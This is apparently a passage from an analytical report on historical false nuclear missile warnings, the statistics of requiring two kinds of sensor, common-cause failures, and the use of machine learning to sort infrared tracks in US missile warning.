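| October 1960, Thule | Radar's interpretation of echoes from the moon | Radar | Staff soon recognised it as false, with no warning satellites to consult |
| 21 June 1978, PARCS | Radar site's computer | Radar | PARCS should not have been the first to report; NORAD found the computer mistake |
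| 3 October 1979, Mount Hebo | Radar's interpretation of a falling rocket body | Radar | No second radar confirmed it, and the predicted impact time was passing |
| September 1983, Soviet Union | Satellite warning system | Infrared | Duty officer's doubts |
| 9 November 1979, NORAD | Simulated data in the central computer | None | Sensors showed no launches |
| 28 May, 3 June and 6 June 1980, NORAD | Chip in the link to other command posts | None | Direct sensor feeds showed nothing, the pattern was illogical, and command posts saw different numbers |
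| 15 March 1980, Kuril Islands | Estimate of where a real missile was heading | The launches were real | Officers placed the impacts in Kamchatka |
| 25 January 1995, Norway | Russian interpretation of a real research rocket | Radar | Probably the absence of any wider attack |

The list of false warnings is incomplete. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), those during the Cuban missile crisis remained virtually unknown for many years. Even official counts differ. Odom (1978), in *Daily Report Item*, called the threat assessment conference of 21 June the third that year, but NORAD later told Marsh there were only two in all of 1978.

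### Errors at the radar sites

In October 1960 a radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, and the system generated a report of a missile attack. An echo from the moon takes about 2.6 seconds to return, and by then the radar has sent out more pulses. The computer probably matched the echoes to these later pulses and so calculated far too short a distance. Staff quickly understood that the report was false, according to the National Security Archive, but they had no second kind of sensor to help them.

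By 1978 officers could check a warning against the order in which the sensors should report. PARCS, the radar in North Dakota, detects ICBMs only in the last part of their flight, by which time the satellites and northern radars should already have reported a real attack. After PARCS reported an attack on 21 June, Odom told Brzezinski that a real one had been very unlikely from the beginning because PARCS comes so late in this sequence. The conference lasted seven minutes and ended when NORAD found a computer mistake in the PARCS system. Radar normally confirms a satellite warning, but satellites can also provide a check on radar, since a radar report of a missile is suspect if no satellite detected the launch.

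The Mount Hebo alarm was harder to dismiss because the radar had detected a real falling object. It registered the object as a submarine-launched missile, according to the National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980*. Odom's *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979) reported that one of three West Coast radars had indicated a launch "with high confidence" and an impact 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Procedure called for the Pentagon's duty officer to start a "NUCFLASH" call that would have included Brzezinski, the Secretary of Defense and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The officer considered the call but did not start it, because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

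Neither of these checks was dual phenomenology. Another radar is the same kind of sensor and might well have tracked the same rocket body. The duty officer could then have taken its report as confirmation and made the call. Satellites were better able to expose the mistake, because a missile launched off the coast would have had a burning motor, unlike a dead rocket stage. Odom doesn't mention the satellites. Either the officers gave little weight to the lack of a satellite detection, or he left it out of a short memorandum.

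His account also shows that the word "confidence" can mislead. NORAD repeatedly reported high confidence "in the system" when only one radar had reported. A few weeks earlier, PARCS had produced another high-confidence track, which Odom called accurate, although the object was falling space debris. Both times, the phrase seems to have meant that the sensor was working properly. In Marsh's account of 1985, it meant that more than one family of sensors had detected the launch. People who hear the phrase in a conference therefore need to ask which meaning is intended.

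Test data could also enter the system at a sensor site. A memorandum published by the National Security Archive describes two such mistakes. In one, a PAVE PAWS computer processed a simulated target as real and the report went to NORAD. In the other, on 6 March, an operator's error in Colorado caused the satellite station in Australia to set a switch wrongly and transmit test data as real. Staff recognised both mistakes, and neither went beyond a missile display conference. PAVE PAWS and the satellites fed all four command posts directly, so such data could probably have reached every post without passing through NORAD's computers, though the other kind of sensor would still have shown nothing.

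### Simulated data at NORAD, November 1979

The false attack warning of 9 November 1979 entered the warning system further along, in NORAD's own computers. Staff were testing software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation appeared on the regular warning display. The system automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom, as it was designed to, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Alarm*, a report to the president. The National Security Archive says newspapers distorted the event by blaming someone for loading an exercise tape by mistake. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure.

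Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, wrote that the simulation's displays had the unmistakable signatures of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard. Missile crews went on their highest alert, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group.

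The sensors then exposed the error. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that leaders decided against retaliation after six minutes, when satellite data had not confirmed any missiles. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the test data ran for three minutes and that eight minutes passed before NORAD was confident that no attack was under way. The two times probably refer to different decisions.

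A realistic simulation of such an attack would normally include satellite detections followed by matching radar tracks. If this one did, an officer who looked only at NORAD's display would have seen two kinds of sensor appear to agree, although neither had detected anything. The second kind of sensor was useful only to someone who could check data from before the error entered the system. Software that fuses data from the two sensors creates the same need to check the earlier data.

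When Senator Hart asked why nobody had told President Carter, NORAD officers replied that they had thought almost from the start that the warning was very probably false. But Carter wrote on Brown's report that the matter "should have been reported to me immediately", according to *National Security Policy*, a collection of government records from the Office of the Historian.

NORAD had already asked for a separate test computer, but the request failed for lack of funds. After the alarm, the Pentagon approved a separate test facility in less than two months. Hart and Goldwater said such approval normally took 12 to 18 months. The facility began operating on 29 September 1980, after the next failure had occurred.

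### The faulty chip of June 1980

The June 1980 fault arose after NORAD's computers had finished their analysis. A device called a communications multiplexer put the results into messages for the other command posts. It also sent filler messages continuously so that each post could check that its line was open. These had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros in place of the numbers of missiles. A faulty chip replaced some zeros with 2s, so 000 could become 002 or 200. Hart and Goldwater found that the 2s went to random command posts and appeared in random fields of the message.

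NORAD's display received its data by another route and never showed the false numbers. Its staff could not see what their equipment was sending to everyone else. The numbers below come mainly from the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Secretary of Defense Harold Brown's memorandum to President Carter about the incidents.

| Date | Strategic Air Command | Pentagon centre | Alternate centre, Maryland | NORAD |
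|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | 2,020 missiles | Nothing | 9,000 missiles | Nothing |
| 3 June | 2, then 200 SLBMs; later 2,020 ICBMs | 200 SLBMs; later 220 ICBMs | Nothing | Nothing |
| 6 June | 2,000 ICBMs | 6 missiles | 2,020 missiles | Nothing |

The false data of 28 May lasted about six seconds. Nobody called a conference, but NORAD began a technical investigation.

At about 2:26 in the morning on 3 June, Strategic Air Command's display showed two SLBMs, and 18 seconds later it showed many more. Its staff telephoned NORAD, which had no indication of a launch. Within two minutes of the first false display, the duty controller ordered bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The display soon cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board. After six minutes the display filled again, this time with ICBMs. After 12 minutes the false SLBMs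 appeared at the Pentagon, where the duty officer opened a missile display conference. Shortly afterwards the Pentagon's display showed 220 ICBMs, all of which had supposedly landed.

The National Security Archive's *3/6 June False Indications*, a NORAD talking paper from July 1980, puts the start of that conference 14 minutes after the first false display. The duty officer upgraded it to a threat assessment conference about ten minutes later. It ended after 32 minutes, and Strategic Air Command ended its alert a minute after that. Brown assured Carter that the duty officers had known from the beginning that the alarm was probably false, but if they had, they still took half an hour to close the incident.

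NORAD installed a software trap to catch a recurrence and ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault. On 6 June the error came back, and the trap did not stop it. Once again, bomber crews started their engines although the direct sensor feeds showed nothing. NORAD formally reported that there was no attack three and a half minutes after the first display, but Strategic Air Command stayed on alert for 17 minutes.

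Investigators never fully proved the chip's role. Putting 2s in place of zeros cannot produce 9,000 or 6, so it does not explain every number in the table. The suspect circuit, which cost 46 cents, did not fail again when tested. When Brown reported this in July, Carter put an exclamation mark beside the statement, according to the National Security Archive.

### Comparing direct and processed data

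According to Hart and Goldwater, officers rejected the June warnings because the sensors had detected no missiles, the displays did not follow the sequence of a real attack, and the command posts were receiving significantly different numbers.

The computer's output was easy to compare with the sensor indications because both appeared on the same boards, according to the U.S. Department of Defense memorandum, and the direct sensor feeds did not pass through the faulty multiplexer. NORAD could also see that all the sensor systems were working properly, according to a fact sheet published by the National Security Archive. This made the lack of detections much stronger evidence that the warning was false, because a broken sensor would also have detected nothing.

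For the false ICBMs, the comparison also involved two kinds of sensor, radar and satellite. Strategic Air Command's display attributed 2,020 of them to the northern warning radars. The command could not check the radar data directly because those radars reported only to NORAD. But it received satellite data directly, and the satellites should have detected a launch that large minutes before any radar did.

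The other two grounds for doubt, random numbers and disagreement between command posts, would not have helped in November 1979, because the simulated attack followed a logical pattern and appeared at NORAD, Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon at the same time. Of the three checks, only the direct sensor data exposed both errors.

According to Hart and Goldwater, the rule that Strategic Air Command adopted after June was to compare direct data with processed data before alerting crews, but other accounts differ. According to a Pacific Command history published by the National Security Archive, the Joint Chiefs ordered on 12 and 27 June 1980 that nobody raise force posture or move forces in response to computer-generated warnings unless direct sensor data confirmed the threat. Under NORAD's talking paper, Strategic Air Command could apparently act on either direct data or a NORAD report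 of medium or high "system confidence". On 13 June Brown told Carter that Strategic Air Command would still take precautions in response to any warning indication.

The exact rule remains classified. In January 2025 the U.S. government declassified *False Missile Alerts* (1980), a Department of Defense memorandum about the conference call that clarified the procedures, but withheld the passage stating them. None of the public versions of the rule requires direct data from two kinds of sensor. They guard against faulty processing, so direct data containing a sensor's own error could still satisfy them.

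Engineers also added error-detecting codes to the messages, removed the missile counts from the filler, and gave NORAD a display of what it was transmitting. An alarm at NORAD now sounded whenever a message with missile numbers went out. A permanently open telephone line, called "Voice Tell", let one centre warn the others that a display was wrong.

NORAD also switched to a backup computer with completely different hardware and software, which sent the same information to every command post. This avoided the faulty equipment, but if the backup had produced a false warning, every post might have displayed the same one, without the differences between displays that could help expose the error.

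### What the Senate report criticised

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked, because people evaluated the false data correctly and took no irrevocable step. They defended the order to the bomber crews as a prudent way to protect the aircraft. But they noticed "an air of confusion" after the officers decided the data were false, and asked whether the same officers could have handled a real attack that followed stray data. Brown also worried that repeated false alarms might cause people to ignore a real one.

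The senators doubted that a checklist could cover every scenario, and two cases support them. At Mount Hebo, the duty officer did less than procedure called for. On 3 June, another officer used a threat assessment conference to end an alarm that everyone thought was false.

The senators' strongest criticism was that management was divided. Strategic Air Command ran the sensors, another Air Force command ran the communications, a third developed new equipment, and NORAD's parent command ran the command post and interpreted the data. The senators found no evidence that this division had contributed to the June alarms, but they wanted one commander to manage the resources. They also wanted judging whether an attack was under way to stay separate from responding to it, because the two tasks would occur under great pressure and involve different considerations.

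The other concern was that the Pentagon bought warning computers under the same rules as payroll computers. A typical upgrade took five to seven years. NORAD's system was conceived in 1968 and entered service in 1979.

Stanford political scientist Scott Sagan argued, according to the National Security Archive's summary, that the same false alerts could have been more dangerous during a political crisis or if Soviet missile tests had taken place at the same time. A simultaneous test would have weakened the officers' best check, because the direct feeds would have shown a real launch. *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980) put Soviet test launches at about 50 to 60 a year. If they occurred at random times, the chance of one during a given half-hour alarm would be about 0.3 percent (55 × 0.5 ÷ 8,760). That chance is small, but the timing of launches might not be random in a crisis.

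### Real rockets with an unclear purpose

Most Soviet missile tests caused little trouble because their tracks pointed away from North America. The Kuril Islands launches, on the evening of 14 March 1980 in Washington, were an exception. Strategic Air Command changed its readiness at 21:30. At 21:32 a threat assessment conference opened and the emergency command aircraft began to roll. The officers closed the conference at 21:37, after determining that the missiles had come down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East. Odom wrote of two missiles and Hart and Goldwater counted four, but the sources agree that the missiles were real, so another kind of sensor could have helped only by improving the track.

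On 25 January 1995, Russian radars detected a Norwegian research rocket, causing an alarm that even a good track of the rocket might not have resolved. *A Route to Armageddon* (Postol, 2022) reconstructs the flight. The last of the rocket's four stages burned out after 93 seconds, at a height of 156 km. Its 115 kg payload coasted up to 1,383 km, nearly 12 minutes after launch, and came down after 22 minutes about 1,830 km from the launch site. Postol attributes the alarm to the possibility that a nuclear explosion at high altitude could blind the Russian early warning radar at Olenegorsk. X-rays from the explosion would ionise the air 60 to 80 km up, and that layer would absorb the radar's signals while other missiles approached behind it.

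A predicted impact in the sea would not have shown that the rocket was harmless, because a warhead meant to blind a radar explodes in flight. The Russians also could not have waited for the rocket to land. Postol estimates that their leaders would have only seven to eight minutes of radar warning of a submarine attack, and the research rocket was still climbing at that point.

If a satellite had detected the rocket's plume, that would only have confirmed that the rocket existed. The more useful evidence came from satellites monitoring other areas. Postol titles the episode "The Dog that Didn't Bark" and notes that Russia then had all nine satellites it needed for round-the-clock coverage from their orbits. He seems to mean that these satellites would have detected missiles leaving the US missile fields, and detected none. That would be strong evidence against an attack with land-based missiles,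 but weaker evidence against a submarine attack, because submarines can launch from areas those satellites did not watch.

### The Soviet alarm of September 1983

In September 1983 a Soviet warning system indicated that US missiles were approaching. According to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), the system had malfunctioned, and only an overnight officer's doubts stopped a retaliatory launch. This probably overstates the power of the officer, Stanislav Petrov, who assessed warnings but did not control missiles. The usual explanation for the false warning is that the satellites registered sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket exhaust.

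Dual phenomenology is meant to catch this kind of error. Radar does not detect sunlight reflected off clouds, so the Soviet radars would have contradicted the satellites by the time real missiles would have risen above their horizon. Petrov had to judge the warning before then. He apparently reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. This led him to the right conclusion, but the same reasoning would not have exposed the false mass raid on NORAD's displays in 1979, and it would dismiss a small real attack.

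### What the second sensor contributed

In the US record, the PARCS alarm of June 1978 is the only clear case of officers doubting a sensor's false report because other kinds of sensor should already have reported an attack. The lack of sensor reports also exposed the errors of November 1979 and June 1980, but in those cases it hardly mattered that the sensors worked on different physical principles. A single direct satellite feed would have contradicted the displays, because it bypassed the faulty equipment.

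This count may understate the rule's value, since it covers only alarms serious enough to leave written records. Officers may have dismissed others because radar detected nothing. But if the thousands of routine display conferences took the two minutes or so that Marsh allowed, they would have ended before a radar could have detected a missile, so officers must have dismissed most false satellite detections on other grounds, such as the source's signature or direction. The radars would then have mattered mainly for the rare false detections that passed those early checks.

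Two sensors that agree can establish that a missile is in flight and roughly where it will land, but not whether it carries a warhead or why someone launched it. In March 1980 the landing point was enough to determine whether the launch was an attack, but in 1995 it might not have been. When the landing point is not enough, officers have to rely on other evidence, such as advance notice of a test or the absence of launches elsewhere.

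## Calculating the protection a second sensor gives

How well a second sensor protects against false warnings depends on how often both sensors give a false alarm at the same time. Marsh calculated in 1985 that chance alone would produce such a double alarm about once in 19,467 years. That figure holds only if the two sensors never err for the same reason. If even a very small share of their false alarms had a shared cause, double alarms would be far more frequent.

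### Marsh's estimate

To compare launch-on-warning with launch-under-attack, Marsh counted the six threat assessment conferences of 1978 to 1980 as false alarms and averaged them to one a year. Under launch-on-warning, a single false alarm could lead the president to fire, so the expected wait for an accidental war might be as short as a year. Under launch-under-attack, an accidental war would also require an overlapping false alarm from another kind of sensor.

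She modelled the alarms as a Poisson process, which means that they arrive at random at a constant average rate and that one alarm has no effect on when the next begins. Her figures imply that a false ICBM alarm lasts 30 minutes, the flight time of a real missile. Executing a launch order takes at least three minutes, so she required the two alarms to overlap for that long. The later alarm therefore had to begin within 27 minutes of the earlier one. A year has 525,600 minutes, so at one alarm a year the chance of this is

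*P* = 1 − e^(−27/525,600) ≈ 27/525,600 ≈ 0.00005

Only about one alarm in 19,467 would be followed so closely by another. At one alarm a year, that would happen about once every 19,467 years. For a submarine-launched missile with a 12-minute flight, the window shrinks to nine minutes and the interval grows to 58,400 years.

The result is sensitive to the alarm rate, because doubling the rate makes coincidences four times as frequent. Marsh divided six alarms by six years, but her data cover seven years, and all six alarms occurred between 1978 and 1980. The seven-year average would give a wait of about 26,500 years, and the rate for those three years, two alarms a year, would give about 4,900.

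Her other assumptions push the estimate in different directions.

| Assumption | Effect on the estimate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One combined alarm rate covers both kinds of sensor | Cautious | Two radar alarms count as a coincidence. If each kind produced half the alarms and only mixed pairs counted, the wait would double |
| Any two alarms in the window count, wherever they place the launch | Cautious | Marsh says the launch and impact points would have to agree approximately |
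| Every false alarm lasts for a full missile flight | Cautious | With alarms of seven minutes, like the PARCS conference of June 1978, the wait would be 131,400 years |
| An overlap is enough for a launch | Cautious | The president could still decide not to fire |
| False alarms on different sensors are independent | Optimistic | One event or fault could produce both |
| The alarm rate is constant and the country is at peace | Optimistic | Alarms may cluster, especially in a crisis |
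| Computers are highly reliable, and nobody sabotages or mishandles communications | Optimistic | These failures can affect data from both sensors |

Marsh called the calculation very restrictive because of the combined rate. Marsh also presented 19,467 years as a lower bound, but this holds only if the optimistic assumptions are true.

Her count of alarms is also a poor measure of how often the sensors err. At least two of the six alarms, in November 1979 and June 1980, began in NORAD's computers, and no documented alarm began with an infrared satellite's mistake. The simulated attack that caused the November alarm may also have looked like a double detection on NORAD's display, in which case one of her six alarms was already a double alarm.

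*On Assessing the Risk of Nuclear War* (Scouras, 2021) reviewed a sample of estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war and found them all of questionable validity, because they were either intuitive or based on very simple analyses. Marsh's estimate is very simple too. It shows how the wait depends on the alarm rate and the time window, but it can't support her conclusion that the United States would probably never launch by accident with a launch-under-attack policy.

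### What counts as a false alarm

Linn Sennott, a mathematician at Illinois State University, had already studied the problem with Brian Crissey, using a computer simulation and queuing theory. In their model, war followed if officers could not resolve a false alarm before it was too late to launch. They counted every display conference on a possible threat as a false alarm, which gives 255 false alarms for 1983. Marsh objected that NORAD did not define false alarms this way.

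Sennott returned to the subject in an essay, *Overlapping False Alarms: Reason for Concern?* A later model, in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013), combined Poisson processes with fault trees, which are diagrams of the combinations of failures that could lead to war. The article's *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) assumes that officers need one to six minutes to resolve a display conference, with 3.5 minutes most likely. This range draws on Sennott's essay and an earlier paper.

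The 255 conferences of 1983, at 3.5 minutes each, would take up about 0.17 percent of the year. If they began at random, one would start while another was still open about once every two years and four months. Marsh's alarms would overlap once in thousands of years. The difference comes mostly from what each count includes. Most display conferences dealt with weak evidence that officers soon dismissed, so an overlap between two of them would rarely look like a confirmed attack.

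Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) concluded from NORAD's data in *Accidental Nuclear War* that, under a launch-on-warning policy, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would have about a 50 percent chance of occurring during a lengthy crisis. If the crisis lasted 30 days, as long as US forces spent on heightened alert during the Cuban missile crisis, that chance would require about eight such alarms a year, compared with Marsh's one. Their estimate does not contradict her figure for double alarms, because it concerns a policy that does not wait for a second sensor.

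### Adding a common cause

Suppose now that a small fraction of false alarms appear in both reports because one fault or event produced them. This fraction is the common-cause share, *c*, which reliability engineers know as the beta factor. With λ false alarms a year and a window of *w* years, double alarms occur at a yearly rate of about

*c*λ + λ²*w*

where *c*λ is the rate from common causes and λ²*w* is the rate from chance. The table uses Marsh's values, one alarm a year and a 27-minute window.

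| Common-cause share | Average interval between double alarms from a common cause | Average interval between all double alarms | Chance of at least one in 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None occur | 19,467 years | 0.3% |
| 0.005% | 20,000 years | About 9,900 years | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | About 950 years | 5% |
| 1% | 100 years | About 99 years | 40% |

A share of 0.005 percent, or one false alarm in 20,000, adds about as much risk as all the independent coincidences together. With a share of 1 percent, a double alarm happens about once a century, and assuming independence makes the system look almost 200 times safer than it is.

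Marsh's data cannot show that the share of alarms with a common cause is small enough to ignore. Even if none of her six alarms had a common cause, the share could still be 10 percent, because at that rate a set of six would include no common-cause alarms more than half the time. A test would have to estimate the share directly, because single alarms are so rare that even a long record without a double alarm proves little.

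Comparing launch points does not solve the problem either. With 100 equally likely launch areas, two independent false alarms would agree on the area only once in about two million years. But a common cause may well put both reports in the same place, as a simulated attack would, and they would then pass the comparison.

For the same reason, engineers can spend effort on the wrong faults. Halving each sensor's false alarms makes independent coincidences a quarter as frequent. But if none of the eliminated alarms had a cause common to both sensors, double alarms from common causes are as frequent as before.

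### The evidence in a single warning

An officer assessing one warning faces the same problem, which Bayes' rule expresses in terms of odds. A report's likelihood ratio is the probability of receiving it during an attack divided by the probability of receiving it when there is none. If the reports are conditionally independent, both in an attack and without one, the officer can multiply:

odds after both reports = prior odds × *L*₁ × *L*₂

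Suppose that the odds of an attack at a given moment are one to a million, and that a report from either sensor multiplies them by 1,000. The infrared report raises the odds to one to 1,000. An independent radar report then raises them to one to one, a 50 percent chance of attack. If the radar report merely repeats the infrared one, the odds stay at one to 1,000, even though the display looks the same.

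The radar report is also much weaker evidence if even a small share of the infrared false alarms have a cause that affects both sensors. Suppose the radar detects 95 percent of attacks and, when the infrared report is false, has a 0.095 percent chance of independently giving a false alarm too. Its likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.00095, or 1,000. If a common cause makes 1 percent of the infrared false alarms appear in the radar report too, the ratio falls to about 87, and the chance of an attack after both reports falls from 50 percent to about 8 percent. If the share is 0.1 percent, the chance of an attack is about 33 percent.

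The prior odds also matter when a system reports how certain it is. Borning (1988), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, says that the false warning from the Thule radar in October 1960 indicated a massive attack with a certainty of 99.9 percent. If the prior odds of an attack were one in a million, a warning would have to multiply them by about a billion to justify that figure. An officer who receives a percentage therefore needs to know whether it includes prior odds and, if so, what they are.

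The prior odds of an attack are higher in a crisis, and NORAD's procedure apparently allowed for this. Barrett and colleagues quote Bruce Blair's book *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War*, according to which NORAD gave infrared satellites, radars and strategic intelligence equal weight, and positive indications from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment. This conflicts with Marsh's account, in which high confidence required two families of sensors. In the numerical example, strategic intelligence would have the same weight as a sensor if it raised the prior odds from one in a million to one in 1,000. One sensor report would then make the odds even. The arithmetic is right if the crisis really has made an attack 1,000 times more likely, but intelligence officers can't measure such a factor with any precision.

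### The price of requiring both

Requiring two detections makes missing a real attack more likely. If each sensor detects 95 percent of attacks and their misses are independent, both detect 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 percent. Nearly one attack in ten would go unconfirmed, whereas a single sensor would miss one in 20. Accepting a report from either sensor would miss one attack in 400, but officers would have to deal with the false alarms of both.

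Common causes can also make both sensors miss the same attack. If each sensor detects 95 percent of attacks and both always miss the same ones, together they will also detect 95 percent, whether a warning requires reports from both sensors or only one.

Designers can recover some of the lost detections by lowering the thresholds. For both sensors to detect 95 percent of attacks, each has to detect about 97.5 percent. If the lower thresholds made each sensor produce ten times as many false alarms, independent coincidences would become 100 times as frequent, or about one every 195 years by Marsh's method. Marsh's claim that nobody can lower the probability of a missed attack without raising that of a mistaken launch holds only for moving the threshold on a single sensor.

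Missing a few more attacks may have little effect on deterrence. Turner (1969), in *Remarks on Warning System Specifications and Structures*, a study for the Institute for Defense Analyses, discussed raising the probability of detection from 95 to 99 percent. He argued that an enemy willing to attack despite such a high chance of detection would most likely do so even if detection were certain. The missed detections would still matter a great deal to a government under attack.

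In practice, there are options between waiting for both kinds of sensor to agree and accepting any report. US officers could continue with a low-confidence assessment when only one kind of sensor had reported. Russian procedures, as Barrett and colleagues quote them from a book edited by Pavel Podvig, allowed a missile attack signal based on radar alone. The criteria for identifying targets could then be somewhat stricter and the tracking time somewhat longer. A stricter threshold protects against weak or ambiguous data, but it may not stop a radar from misidentifying a real object with high confidence.

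### Both-must-agree or joint fusion

A rule that requires both sensors to report an attack reduces each sensor's data to yes or no and discards the strength of the evidence. Suppose each sensor reports an attack when its data multiply the odds of one by at least 100. Infrared data with a factor of 100,000 and a faint radar track with a factor of 20 would fail the rule, even though together they multiply the odds by two million. Two reports with factors of 100 each would pass, with a combined factor of only 10,000.

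Joint fusion combines the sensors' measurements before applying a threshold. If its probability model is right, it can use the faint radar track instead of discarding it. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard theorem in statistics, shows that no other test using the same data detects more attacks at a given false alarm rate than a threshold on the joint likelihood ratio. When the best rule is to require both sensors to agree, joint fusion gives the same answer, so in theory it never does worse than that rule.

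Turner gave another reason to combine data centrally. An enemy might attack with several kinds of weapon at once and use only a few of each. A system that monitored only one kind might detect the activity but could not estimate the size of the whole attack.

The model has to be accurate for events that almost never happen. Nobody has launched a nuclear missile attack on the United States, so designers must use missile tests and simulations to estimate what one would look like. Turner noted that analysts can run only limited tests of tactical warning systems and have to infer from them how the systems would perform. Borning argued that people can trust a complex system only after long use under real conditions, which for nuclear warning would require repeated periods of high alert.

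Data on serious false alarms are almost as scarce. Barrett and colleagues had one suitable case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, for estimating how likely leaders were to launch after a false warning in calm times. They started from a uniform distribution, which treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally plausible and has a mean of one half. One case without a launch lowered the mean to one third. A designer who estimated the common-cause share in this way would need about 20,000 false alarms, none of them shared, to lower the mean to 0.005 percent. Minor false detections are much more numerous, but they may have different causes from the rare alarms that look like an attack.

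A mistake in the model can also let data from one sensor trigger an attack report alone. Suppose the fusion system reports an attack when the combined factor reaches 10,000. A faulty infrared sensor produces data to which the model assigns a factor of 1,000,000. The radar detects nothing, which the model assigns a factor of 1/50. The combined factor is 20,000, so the system reports an attack. A rule requiring both sensors to agree would have prevented confirmation, however large the infrared factor, because the radar detected nothing.

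Neither method removes a common cause. The both-must-agree rule suits confirmation better because it limits the influence of one faulty sensor and does not need an exact model of rare events. Joint fusion is better for decisions that are easy to reverse, such as directing an officer's attention to a faint track or preparing bombers for take-off. Turner likewise thought the tolerable rate of false warnings should depend on the response they would trigger, with the strictest limit for launching missiles.

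### Routes to dependence

**Shared environment.** A solar storm could disturb both infrared and radar measurements, making coincident false alarms more likely even if it doesn't trigger both at the same instant. Suppose all false alarms fall within disturbed periods that take up 1 percent of the year, about three and a half days. Even if they arrive at random within those periods, they will coincide 100 times as often as Marsh calculated, or about once in 195 years. An enemy could also create such conditions deliberately. Turner warned of spoofing, which produces false signals that resemble an attack, and of jamming, which hides the signals of a real one.

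Turner described designs in which the processing centre used data from one warning system to decide when to collect data from another system's sensors. The centre might also change those sensors' settings. He added that very little was known about how best to control such an arrangement. Suppose the radar detects 95 percent of attacks, and its chance of a false report rises from 0.1 to 2 percent when an infrared cue makes its software accept weaker echoes. The likelihood ratio of a radar report then drops from 950 to 47.5, and anyone who still uses the old figure will overstate the odds of attack twentyfold.

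**Shared software.** Separate computers give little protection against an error in a program that they all run. Borning gave the example of the first space shuttle, which had four main flight computers with the same software and a fifth with a different system. A correction to an earlier timing fault left a 1 in 67 chance that the computers would not synchronise when switched on, which delayed the launch. The added complexity of using several computers had made this failure possible.

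Software that matches reports can introduce errors of its own. If it fails to recognise that several detections came from one event, it may count them as several missiles. Turner found that imperfect matching could raise the false-warning rate considerably above what designers would calculate by assuming perfect matching. The June 1980 fault arose even later, after NORAD's computers had analysed the data, so independent sensors could not have prevented it.

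**Shared expectations in a crisis.** People can connect unrelated reports. *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces* (1988) describes how this happened on the night of 5 November 1956, during the Suez crisis and the Hungarian uprising. US commanders in Europe received reports of unidentified jets over Turkey, a hundred Soviet fighters over Syria, a British bomber shot down there and a Soviet fleet moving through the Dardanelles. The jets were swans on a radar screen, the fighters were a much smaller escort for the Syrian president, the bomber had come down because of a mechanical fault, and the fleet was on a long-planned exercise. Officers took the timing of these events as evidence that they were connected.

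A crisis reasonably raises the prior odds of an attack, but it can also make an operator more willing to interpret an ambiguous signal as a missile. Someone who combines the higher odds with the operator's report, without giving the report less weight, counts the crisis twice.

Under the crisis procedures that Barrett and colleagues take from Blair, a report from one kind of sensor could be enough for high confidence in an attack warning. NORAD could also treat the unexplained loss of another sensor as a sign of attack, because saboteurs might have disabled it. In calm times, the missing report would have left the warning unconfirmed. Under the crisis procedures, a solar storm that caused a false alarm on one sensor and disabled the other could have produced two apparent signs of attack.

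## Machine learning in US missile warning

Missile warning relied on automatic sorting long before machine learning. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a Federation of American Scientists paper, traces it to the first missile warning radars, whose computers filtered cluttered echoes, and to DSP, whose software recognised missile plumes by their infrared signatures in the 1970s. (Peter Hays is not the Hayes who analysed SI 534-16.) Engineers wrote the rules for those programs, whereas a machine-learning program derives its rules from past examples. Its developers may therefore find it harder to predict how it will treat an event unlike any of those examples.

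By November 2026 the Space Force and its contractors had publicly described machine learning in missile warning mainly as a way to sort infrared tracks. These accounts do not show that any such program merges satellite and radar data inside ITW/AA. The table lists strategic warning separately from theatre warning, missile defence and space surveillance because software that is good enough for one mission may make too many mistakes for another.

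| Tool or system | Mission | Latest public status | Connection to ITW/AA |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-track filter for SBIRS | Missile warning | Operational use due in 2025, start unconfirmed | Intended for ground stations that serve strategic warning |
| Tools to identify tracked threats | Missile warning | Space Force example of mission-specific AI, March 2026 | Not stated |
| FORGE data processing | Theatre warning and technical intelligence | In operation since September 2025 | Due in 2026, start unconfirmed |
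| FORGE command and control | Control of the infrared satellites | Prototype, completion expected in 2028 | Intended for strategic warning |
| Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine | Space and missile threats | Request to industry, September 2026 | Not stated |
| Golden Dome command and control | Missile defence | In development | Not established |
| RAND's orbital tracking tools | Space surveillance | Built for analysts to try | Separate mission |

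### Sorting infrared tracks

According to Space Systems Command, which buys the Space Force's equipment, warning crews track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. A team won the command's innovation competition with a proposal to apply machine learning to this problem, and the project went into software development.

The two figures are hard to reconcile with other counts. If one event in 1,201 is real, 6,500 events a month would include about five real ones, yet the 2025 video that Hayes cites gives a count of six to 20 missiles for a single quiet shift at Buckley. The counts probably come from different stages of processing, so the ratio is only a rough guide to the workload.

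Northrop Grumman has developed a filter for the same problem. In *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, Reim reported that the company planned to integrate it into the SBIRS ground stations and start operational use in 2025. According to Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026), the software uses features such as speed, shape and altitude to assess whether an object is likely to be a missile. In November 2026, she still wrote that it could help operators "if successful", so it is unclear whether crews use it.

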